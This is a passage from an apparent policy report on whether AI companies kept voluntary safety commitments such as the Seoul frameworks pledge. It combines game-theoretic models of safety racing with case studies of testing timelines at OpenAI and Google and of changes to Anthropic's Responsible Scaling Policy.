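The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025 is much easier to score. By that deadline, four more companies had joined the original 16. A December 2025 copy of METR's tracker listed six signatories that had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, as having failed to honour the commitment. That count fits METR's list if IBM and Samsung are treated as failures.

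People who check the same companies on this point get nearly the same answer, which is not the case for trust and safety teams. The specific wording did not make everyone comply. Ten months after the deadline, two in five signatories had missed it, and the Seoul text provided no penalty. This is some evidence against relying on voluntary promises, even precise ones, but it is weaker than it looks because most of the leading developers did publish, and nobody has shown that the others held back because of competition.

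Reviewers also disagree when they grade what the frameworks contain. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found in February 2025 that ten of the original 16 signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Meta was among the ten, although METR counted it as having published a policy. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* reports that every company's risk thresholds were vague and that the best grade was Anthropic's B-minus. The group also credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing serious dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

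*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria that draw on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, accept that the low scores may be natural for a young field compared with industries that have decades of practice. Their more serious complaint is that the commitments are too vague to tell whether a company has kept them. A company can therefore meet the Seoul deadline with a framework too vague to be enforced.

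### The 2026 index

The newest broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's index of July 2026, which uses evidence up to 3 June. Seven experts graded nine companies on six areas of safety, using 37 indicators. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

These grades cover safety practices in general, so a low grade does not mean that a company broke a promise. Z.ai had promised a safety framework at Seoul and, according to the Future of Life Institute, still had none 16 months after the deadline. But it scored higher than DeepSeek, which had never made the promise. Mistral, another Seoul signatory without a full framework, came last.

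The index's grades are harder to check than the scores of Wang and colleagues. Their rubric was rigid, but anyone can look up the reason for each of the 480 scores and dispute it, as with Anthropic's point for red-teaming. The index's graders could weigh the indicators as they liked, so they could ignore an empty formality, but their individual grades are confidential. Several graders had also taken public positions on AI risk. Stuart Russell, for example, had testified in favor of strict regulation at the 2023 Senate hearing. Future of Life Institute chose the graders for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and the evidence it gave them is public.

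Among the four companies that appear in both assessments, Google ranks third and Meta fourth each time, while Anthropic and OpenAI swap the top two places. This agreement is less reassuring than it would be if the measurements were independent, because both rely mainly on what companies disclose. A careful but secretive company would do badly in both. The index also used a questionnaire, which five of the nine companies completed. Its scores still depend on official statements being truthful, and they leave out the protection of model weights because companies rarely disclose enough about it.

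In its index, the Future of Life Institute observes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published and updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. The timing suggests that the binding rules had some influence, although the companies had already promised such frameworks and might have improved them anyway. Some of the new versions still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

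However, the index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped an important pledge to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Some had made pausing depend on what their competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement. A compliance score can miss this kind of retreat because a company that weakens its promise before having to act on it can still be scored as complying.

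## Economic models of safety under competition

Some companies have made their pledges to pause depend on what their competitors do. Economists study such choices with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions. A two-player game is enough to show how competition can undermine a promise.

Suppose companies A and B are about to release similar models. Each can test its model fully or skip the tests and launch sooner. The table gives their profits in millions of dollars, using invented numbers.

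| | B tests fully | B skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | A earns 50, B earns 50 | A loses 5, B earns 70 |
| **A skips testing** | A earns 70, B loses 5 | A earns 15, B earns 15 |

Companies A and B each choose whether to test or skip testing. If B tests, A earns 50 by testing and 70 by skipping, because skipping lets it launch first and take some of B's customers. If B skips, A loses 5 by testing and earns 15 by skipping. Either way, A is 20 better off skipping, and the same is true for B. Both companies therefore skip and earn 15 each, although they would have earned 50 each if both had tested.

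If A and B promise each other to test, none of these numbers change, so each still gains 20 by breaking the promise. An expected penalty of more than 20 for skipping makes testing the better choice. With an expected penalty of 25, a company that skips testing earns 45 if its rival tests and loses 10 if its rival also skips. Testing is better in both cases, so both companies test and earn 50 each.

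The expected penalty for a breach is the penalty multiplied by the chance that somebody can prove the breach. If a company gains 20 from a breach, the penalty needed to deter it must exceed 40 when that chance is 50%, 80 when it is 25%, and 200 when it is 10%. Vague wording lowers the chance. If a company promised 3,000 recorded attempts by six testers, an investigator can count them, but if it promised "significant attention", it can argue that one tester's week of work was significant, and it may win. A vague law therefore needs a much larger fine than a precise one to have the same effect.

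Vague wording may also lead a court to punish a company that did test. A penalty therefore deters skipping only to the extent that testing lowers the chance of being punished. If testing lowers that chance from 50% to 25%, the penalty has to exceed 80, rather than the 40 that would apply if testing removed the risk entirely.

The penalty can be lost business instead of a fine. A company that breaks its word might lose 30 because customers leave or the government stops buying from it, and then a voluntary promise would work. But the customers have to learn about the breach, so precise wording helps voluntary promises too, by making breaches easier to identify. A law with a maximum fine of 10 would leave skipping profitable even if the regulator caught every offender.

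Promises are also more likely to hold when companies compete again at the next release. If A skips its tests, B can respond by skipping from then on, so A gains 20 once and afterwards earns 15 a round instead of 50. If B always finds out, A loses by breaking the promise as long as it values a dollar in the next round at more than about 36 cents today. If B notices only one breach in four, the figure rises to about 70 cents. Rivals can therefore police each other without a regulator, but only if they care enough about future earnings and can reliably see whether the others are testing.

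### When markets reward testing

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who then worked at OpenAI, examined why a company might test carefully without such a penalty. They described three pressures that work in most industries: customers avoid dangerous products, injured people sue, and regulators step in. In a market that works well, where companies and buyers know how much harm to expect from each product, companies would invest the right amount in safety on their own.

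Askell and colleagues doubted that customers and the threat of liability put enough pressure on AI developers to make their systems safe. Buyers cannot judge the safety of a complex neural network, just as they cannot judge that of aviation software, so they can't choose to pay more for a safer one. Unsafe products can also harm people who didn't buy them. Askell and colleagues cite a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault, which could have injured pedestrians as well as drivers. Much of the harm that red-teamers look for is of this kind, since the victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack may not have bought anything from the model's developer. Lawyers were also unsure who would be liable for harm caused by autonomous systems.

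Markets do better with everyday mistakes. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agency has its own reason to pay for safety. Competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The developer may spend too little, because the fees it negotiates don't fully reward it for making the language model safer. In Tsoy's analysis, a legal minimum raises safety, but a strict one cuts profits and might slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market. The analysis leaves out catastrophic risks, so its results have little bearing on the dangers at the top of the 2023 red-teaming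 list.

The advantage of launching first is also uncertain. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that latecomers can learn from a pioneer's research and wait for clearer regulations, and that their analysis covers only cases where being first brings at least a moderate advantage. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can lead companies to deploy too early to get ahead, or to hold back too long so that rivals bear the risk of experimenting.

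Askell and colleagues list five conditions that help companies cooperate, and four of them correspond to numbers in the two-company table. Cooperation is easier when companies gain a lot if everyone tests (the 50s), do badly if nobody does (the 15s), lose little if they alone test (the −5), and gain little if they alone skip (the 70). The fifth condition, trust, doesn't help with the original numbers, because a company that is certain its rival will test still earns more by skipping.

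Suppose customers notice untested products, so a company that skips testing while its rival tests earns 45 instead of 70. Trust then matters, because each company does best by matching its rival's choice. A company should test if it is at least 80% confident that its rival will. A sincere promise can provide that confidence, even with no penalty for breaking it. If a company that tests alone also earns 10 instead of losing 5, 50% confidence is enough. Much of the disagreement about voluntary commitments is about whether an AI company would gain by skipping tests while its rival tests, as in the table with the 70, or lose by it, as in the table with the 45.

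### More companies, more hostility, more information

In the two-company game, a company either tests fully or not at all. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let each team choose any level of safety in a race to build the first powerful AI. Their model has four variables:

- **n**, the number of teams.
- **s**, the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
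- **c**, a team's capability, a random number between 0 and **μ**. When μ is large, skill matters more to the race than skimping on safety.
- **e**, the teams' hostility to one another, from 0 to 1.

The team with the highest capability minus safety level (c − s) wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0, where e is its hostility toward rivals. At full hostility (e = 1), it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

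Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/n. The equilibrium is where the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). If this formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

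The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), which rises with the number of teams and the level of hostility. The table uses this formula and the formulas for two other cases, with μ set to 1.

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
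| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams can make disaster less likely. If teams know only their own capability, only the weak ones take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1%.

A finding more awkward for supporters of transparency is that teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities, because a team that learns it is behind, or that a rival is close, has a reason to take more risk. The 2023 signatories promised to publish what their AI models could do. But information can't help enforcement in this model, because teams choose their safety level once and nobody can respond to a team that cuts corners. The finding also concerns only information about capabilities, so a report on how a company tested its AI system gives rivals less reason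 to hurry than a report on how powerful the system is, although red-teaming reports often contain both.

Armstrong and colleagues' model has no regulator, but one is easy to add. If a law required every team to keep its safety level, s, at 0.9 or higher, the chance of disaster would be at most 10%, however many teams raced and however much they disliked each other. The regulator would need to measure s, which red-teaming is meant to do.

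Later work supports the result about the number of companies. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same resources among more companies shifts the balance towards speed. In a large enough market, companies race even though they expect reaching their goal to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result by another method and calls these conditions the "suicide region".

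### Restraint without a regulator

Fear of a shared disaster can also make companies more careful. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) worked out when two profit-seeking companies would hold back without government intervention. In their model, each company can change its development speed at any time, while safety research advances steadily. There is no danger as long as the more advanced company stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster that would end both companies' profits could happen at any time.

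The simplest version assumes that the disaster occurs at a constant rate λ. It has three other parameters: how fast a company's own progress raises its profits (α), how fast its rival's progress lowers them (β), and the speed of safety research as a share of the companies' top speed (g).

| Rate of disaster | What the companies can sustain |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not lasting restraint |
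| λ between the two limits | Either racing or restraint |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Restraint, but not unconditional racing |

Faster safety research raises g and lowers both limits, which favours restraint. In the middle range, the result depends on what each company expects the other to do, and a public promise might lead them to show restraint. Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that can see each other's models only after release. The longer a company can hide a new model, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival reacts. If the delay is too long, restraint collapses in much of the middle range. A rule requiring companies to disclose their internal models would therefore help. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite, and the results differ because companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to what they learn.

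Companies in this model fear a disaster because it would end their profits. A harm that falls only on the public gives them no reason to slow down, although Fudenberg and Koh point out that restraint would be easier if companies took social losses into account. Companies' shared fear of disaster is therefore a better basis for promises about losing control of AI than for promises about fraud or bias.

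Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one company credibly commits to slowing down, its rivals should slow down too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives illustrative numbers for how much one company can achieve this way. In its model, three companies divide their computing power between making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. When they race, they use half of it for capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one company almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. If a common rule holds all three to the first company's level, the chance falls to 6%.

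Gan also applies the model to the 2026 accord, which sets no limit on speed. If the accord's audits led every company to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 54%, but the companies would also race harder and spend the other 75% on capability research. Gan points out that turning the accord's four layers into law would make them binding but still leave each company free to choose its speed.

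These figures depend heavily on their inputs. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of competition so that the companies would spend half their computing power on capability research. The model therefore cannot be evidence that real companies race this hard. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25%, the common rule lowers it to about 4%. If it starts below about 12%, the companies won't choose to spend half their computing power on capability research, however strong the competition is.

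*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which paired volunteers chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player one step forward. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff, but it increased the risk of a setback if the player won or tied. Players chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so and, generally, when they were behind.

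Fernández Domingos and Han found this pattern in exploratory analyses, after their preregistered hypotheses had failed. In the test of one of those hypotheses, raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often people played unsafely. A regulator could infer from this that doubling an already large fine may achieve little. However, the participants were volunteers, not companies with lawyers and budgets, and they faced a gamble instead of a fine.

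### A voluntary commitment with a penalty

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) makes the best case in this literature for voluntary commitments. In its model, companies race in pairs for a large prize. Working safely costs more and takes longer. A company that ignores precautions moves s times as fast, but it may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

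With s at 1.5, risk falls into three ranges. Above about 78% (1 − 1/(3s)), companies tend to choose safety without encouragement. Below about 33% (1 − 1/s), both companies are better off if both rush. Between these figures, both would be better off working safely, but rushing spreads because each company gains individually by doing it. A rule that punished all rushing would help in the middle range but block useful work when the risk is low. Han and colleagues argue that regulators often cannot tell which range a new technology is in until people have adopted it widely.

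Han and colleagues propose that companies choose whether to sign an agreement to work safely. A company that openly refuses can rush without penalty. If a company signs and then rushes, its partner or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. They then simulate a population in which companies copy the strategies that earn most. At low risk, most companies refuse to sign and rush. In the lower part of the middle range of risk, the most common strategy is to sign the agreement, keep it and punish partners who break it. At higher risk, most companies work safely without signing anything.

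In the middle range, a company gains no lead by refusing to sign, because companies that have signed work safely only when competing against others that have signed, and rush when competing against one that refuses.

The result depends on punishment. If punishing a company that breaks the agreement slows the punisher just as much, some companies sign and rush anyway. Han and colleagues call sanctions "essential" and propose a voluntary "hard law" mechanism, in which companies are free to stay out but the commitment binds those that join. The 2023 commitments and the 2026 accord are also voluntary, but they do not bind the companies that join.

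Han and colleagues also make breaches easy to identify. Every action in their model is either safe or unsafe, so there is no vague term like "significant attention" to dispute, and the model has no variable for the chance that a breach goes unnoticed. If partners caught only a quarter of breaches, punishment would have to be about four times as severe to deter them equally well. Because the alternative they compare with voluntary agreements also punishes offenders, their results cannot show that an unenforced promise works as well as a law.

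Another weakness of the claim about over-regulation is that, in this model, the careless company loses its winnings in a disaster but no one outside the race is harmed. A 20% risk that two companies would accept might be unacceptable to the people living near the disaster. Including their losses in the model would shrink the range in which rushing is good for society and weaken the case for letting companies opt out.

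### Precise rules and general duties

The penalty calculation favours precise wording, but a legislature that wants to bind companies still has to decide how much detail to fix in advance. It can write a precise rule, such as "test for 20 working days before release", or a general duty, such as "take reasonable care". Lawyers often call general duties "standards", but these are different from red-teaming standards.

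Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes when a law gets its content from how detailed it is, two questions that people often confuse. A rule has its content before anyone acts, while a general duty gets it afterwards, when a court decides what the duty required. Either can be simple or detailed. A speed limit is a very simple rule, and a court's judgment about reasonable care can run to many pages. A general duty may therefore become quite specific over time, but the first companies to act under it have to guess what it requires.

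The timing affects who has to work out what good conduct is. A lawmaker writing a rule does this once, whereas under a general duty each company has to do it for itself, and a court may do it again later. If designing a good cyberattack test cost a regulator $5 million once, or cost companies $1 million at each release, the rule would become cheaper after five releases, unless the technology had changed so much by then that the regulator had to start again. This argument for rules is weaker for frontier AI than for road traffic, because frontier AI changes quickly and has few companies to share the benefit of a rule.

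Competition is another reason to prefer precise rules to a general standard such as "reasonable care." If two companies interpret that standard differently, the one with the looser interpretation launches first. The more careful company then faces the same competitive pressure as it did under a voluntary commitment, at least until a court rules against its rival. A precise rule sets the same minimum for both companies from the start.

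*From Principles to Rules* treats each requirement separately, considering the maximum level of detail it should have and who should specify it. The paper applies this approach to nine safety practices, including red-teaming and the protection of model weights. A legislature could, for example, set the deadline for a company to report its tests but leave the choice of tests to an agency.

That division of labour partly answers the most common complaint about detailed rules, that they go out of date quickly. A list of jailbreak prompts may be useless within months, but a duty to publish a test report five days before release should still make sense in ten years. But agencies can be slow too, as NIST was with its misuse guidelines. Until an agency catches up, companies may have to run obsolete tests, and they can truthfully say they have complied with the law.

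Detailed rules can also encourage box-ticking, where a company does exactly what the list requires and ignores a danger its staff all know about. One response is to combine a precise minimum with a general duty to deal with serious known risks, so that passing the listed tests is not a complete defence. This brings back some of the uncertainty that precise rules remove, though only for risks beyond the minimum. General duties do not prevent box-ticking either, because a company can write a long safety policy, file it and claim that this amounts to reasonable care.

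Amodei's objection that a rule may require the wrong test is the most serious. A legislature can reduce this risk by letting a company substitute another test once it shows the regulator that the new test finds at least as many failures. It can also require companies to publish their results, so that researchers notice when models that passed start failing in use. Specific rules have an advantage here because researchers can show that a particular test misses failures, which they cannot do for a requirement of "adequate testing".

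Under a voluntary promise, a company can drop a bad test immediately, but it can drop a good one just as quickly when its model is about to fail it. Requiring an outside body to approve changes would slow both decisions, so the value of that requirement depends on which one companies would make more often.

A regulator can also start with a general duty and write more precise rules as it learns which tests work, moving in the direction that the title *From Principles to Rules* describes. But enforcement would be weakest in the early years, when breaches are hardest to prove. Regulators could partly compensate with larger penalties and more frequent inspections, if they had staff who understood what they were inspecting.

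### The numbers nobody has

A legislature cannot use these models to decide how large a penalty to set, because nobody has measured the real payoffs. In the two-company game, a company gains 20 by skipping its tests. Finding the real figure would require knowing how much income a company loses by launching a month later, how many of the lost customers come back, and how much an accident would cost the company itself. A fine of $20 million might deter a small developer but would do little to deter one that expected to lose $500 million from the delay.

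Companies can estimate some of these amounts better than outsiders, but they have reasons to misstate them. A company lobbying against a rule may exaggerate the cost of testing, and one promoting its own promises may exaggerate how much breaking them would hurt its reputation. The chance of proving a breach is just as hard to estimate before a law exists, because it depends on how the law will be worded and who will investigate.

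The models also assume that each company acts as a single agent motivated by profit. Askell and colleagues thought this was false, since employees and managers also care about the people their products affect. They used the assumption as a rough worst case and warned that treating companies as if they cared only about profit could make them behave that way.

Company decisions provide indirect evidence about the payoffs. A company that delays a launch to finish its tests shows that it valued the tests, or feared the consequences of skipping them, more than the sales it gave up. Launching on a rival's date with the tests unfinished shows that the sales mattered more to it.

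## What companies did when promises met deadlines and rivals

OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 gave outsiders an early look at how a signatory of the 2023 commitments would handle testing close to a launch. OpenAI had promised the White House to test new models internally and externally. It had also written its own framework for catastrophic risks, which called for highly trained biologists and outside auditors if the risks seemed high enough. GPT-4o was the first major launch under that framework.

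That July, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date and that testers had compressed the evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees. The company had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," said one of the Post's anonymous sources.

OpenAI disputed that verdict. A representative of the testing team confirmed that the evaluations had taken a week, and called the timing "squeezed" but sufficient. The team had begun practice runs a few weeks before the launch and had evaluators ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also agreed with executives that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A spokesperson said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and had held back some multimedia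 features at first to continue its safety work.

The evidence that testing took a week is therefore strong, but the evidence about the reason is weaker. Many employees expected GPT-4o to pass, so the leaders may honestly have thought a week was enough. The fallback plan supports this reading, because a company that didn't care about the results wouldn't have needed one. But the team warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises the leaders, that the group would have little time to analyse them. A result that took several days to interpret might have come too late for the fallback. The Post did not report why the leaders chose that date, so the case is evidence that a deadline limited the time for testing, but not that a rival caused the deadline.

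A one-week test didn't break the 2023 promise, because the promise set no minimum length for tests. OpenAI said it would allow more time in future but didn't say how much.

### Spring 2025

In early March 2025, news outlets reported that Anthropic had removed several of the 2023 commitments from its website the week before, including pledges to share information about managing AI risks and to research bias. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* credits the discovery to The Midas Project. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company still intended to honour its commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025).

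Deleting the promises from a web page didn't cancel them, but it made them a little harder for outsiders to find and check. A rival's launch doesn't seem to have been involved. Politics is a more natural explanation, since Trump had revoked Biden's executive order in January, but it may not be the whole one, because Anthropic left up another Biden-era pledge, on sexual abuse imagery. In July 2026 Anthropic was still using the same part of its website to match its practices to other promises, such as the Seoul commitments and a G7 code of conduct.

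On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro for anyone to use for free, without publishing a model card. It advertised that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, listed three sets of promises that the missing model card seemed to violate: the 2023 commitments, the G7 code and the Seoul commitments. The July 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful than the industry's frontier, but Google's advertising makes it hard to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell outside that scope.

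On 2 April, Google said it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day, its head of product for Gemini said there was no card because Google considered the release "experimental", according to the timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. A six-page card appeared about three weeks after the launch. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". A longer report followed in late June.

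In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter calling the delay a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, published the letter. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its checks included testing by Britain's AISI. But it told TIME that it had shared the model with AISI only after the release, so AISI's findings could not have affected the decision to launch.

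The dates are public and Google did not dispute them, so they are better evidence than an anonymous complaint. It is less certain that Google broke its word, because neither the 2023 text nor the Seoul text sets a deadline for a report. The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model and to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, which would have closed that gap. They also asked it to name the outside testers and give the dates of their tests.

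Bankston blamed a "competitive rush", and Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute also pointed to the pressure to be first. Neither worked at Google, so both were inferring its motives. If Google had finished its tests before the launch, as it said, writing six pages should have taken days and would hardly have slowed it against its rivals. In that case, carelessness or a habit of documenting only finished products explains the delay about as well as competition does. Competition becomes the better explanation if the tests were incomplete or the results were awkward, but the public can't find out. OpenAI had also been weeks late that year with the system card for Deep Research, its research tool.

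On 10 April the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days. Its sources were eight people who worked for OpenAI or tested its models from outside, according to JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). City AM's summary of the report, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, said testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 and now sometimes had less than a week. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about it, OpenAI referred to its newly updated safety framework.

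Eight sources are better than three, but GPT-4 is a demanding baseline for testing time because testers in 2023 were still working out how to examine such a model. Automated tests can also do overnight what once took people weeks, so fewer days could include more testing. Counting attempts and hours of expert work would be fairer than counting days. But automation helps much less with the slow work of outside specialists, and some of the people complaining were outside testers. The report also came only nine months after OpenAI had said it would allow more time. OpenAI did not say how much more, so nobody can show that it broke that commitment.

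OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the same month without a safety report, saying it was "not a frontier model". Nolan notes that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, outperformed it on many benchmarks. This looks like an honest use of the 2023 scope clause, so there was probably no breach. But a model that isn't at the frontier can still bring new risks to customers who switch to it. An executive at the security company SplxAI told CyberScoop that his team had needed four or five hours to write instructions that made GPT-4.1 behave securely. He thought less expert customers would probably reuse the instructions they had written for its predecessor and expose themselves to new weaknesses.

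Also in April, OpenAI revised its safety framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The revision also allowed OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones.

That clause makes the promise depend on what rivals do. It might discourage a rival from weakening its safeguards, because a company gains less by going first if it expects others to follow. But it also means one careless developer could lead a careful one to lower its safeguards, and OpenAI would decide for itself whether the rival's model met the condition.

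### Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than any earlier model had. Its Responsible Scaling Policy required these safeguards once a model could significantly help people with modest skills make chemical or biological weapons. They included classifiers that check users' requests and the model's answers, and tighter protection of the model's weights.

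Anthropic (2026) later wrote that models had sometimes approached its thresholds without clearly crossing them, particularly for biology, and that it had applied the safeguards in such cases as a precaution. It could probably have used that doubt as an excuse to wait and save money. No law required the safeguards, so this is an example of a specific voluntary promise leading a company to spend money on safety. Anthropic says its engineers also built better classifiers because of the promise.

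The case is weaker evidence if keeping the promise cost little, and Anthropic called the cost "reasonable". In the two-company game, this is like a company keeping its promise when breaking it would gain 2 instead of 20.

The same month, Anthropic also narrowed what the safeguards had to achieve. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), on 14 May 2025 the company stopped requiring its security to withstand sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a foreign state. Before then, the only insiders it had explicitly excluded were the most sophisticated state-backed ones.

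Anthropic argued that the danger came from many people using an unguarded model, that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to cause this, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. The argument is plausible, but a single thief could post the weights online for many people to use. The change may have corrected a standard that was too broad for the threat, or weakened one that Anthropic was about to miss. The timing gives reason to suspect the latter but doesn't prove it.

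### The pause pledge

In the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic described the framework as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. If Anthropic could not build the safeguards in time, it would have to stop. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge.

The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Some of its earlier promises are now industry recommendations, including security strong enough to stop foreign governments from stealing a model's weights. Williams and Freund found in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had lowered its commitments about future safeguards but not any safeguard already in place.

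Anthropic emphasised rivalry in its explanation. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Large sums were at stake. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* reported soon afterwards that OpenAI had raised $110 billion and Anthropic $30 billion.

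Anthropic also gave reasons that did not involve competitors. Its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A single company might also be unable to build some of the strongest safeguards. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

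But these other reasons alone do not justify dropping the pledge. Under the old policy, a company that couldn't build a necessary safeguard was supposed to pause, and one that was unsure about a threshold could take precautions, as Anthropic had done with Opus 4. A company that can't build the safeguards has a reason to abandon the pledge only if pausing would hurt it too much, and much of that harm comes from rivals who keep going. This case is the best evidence here for Blumenthal's argument about competition, because the company itself described the mechanism.

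This is still not a case of a company breaking a promise under pressure. Anthropic said the situation it feared had not yet arisen. The pledge was also weaker than many people believed. Williams and Freund point to an escape clause in its earlier versions. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely, and they criticise Anthropic for not correcting the impression that the pledge was binding.

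Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came round to it on balance. They reasoned that Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, or kept the pledge and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate the risk it was adding. They thought admitting the problem was better than either. The new policy also requires reports every three to six months on the overall risk from Anthropic's models, including some models only its staff can use. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose its board, the power to request outside reviews of these reports and approve the reviewers.

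However, a report is a weaker restraint than a pause. Williams and Freund expect that if Anthropic published a finding of unacceptable risk and released the model anyway, the public would react less strongly than it would to a broken promise to pause. They also worry that other companies would follow Anthropic in backing away from such a promise but would not publish reports.

The new policy promises to delay models only in two situations. If Anthropic has a clear lead over everyone else, it will delay a "highly capable" model until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its leading competitors can make such a case for their own models and it has not yet matched them. Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless rival. "Highly capable" also sets a very high bar, since it means roughly a model that could do the work of large,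 top-tier research teams in fields such as energy or weapons development.

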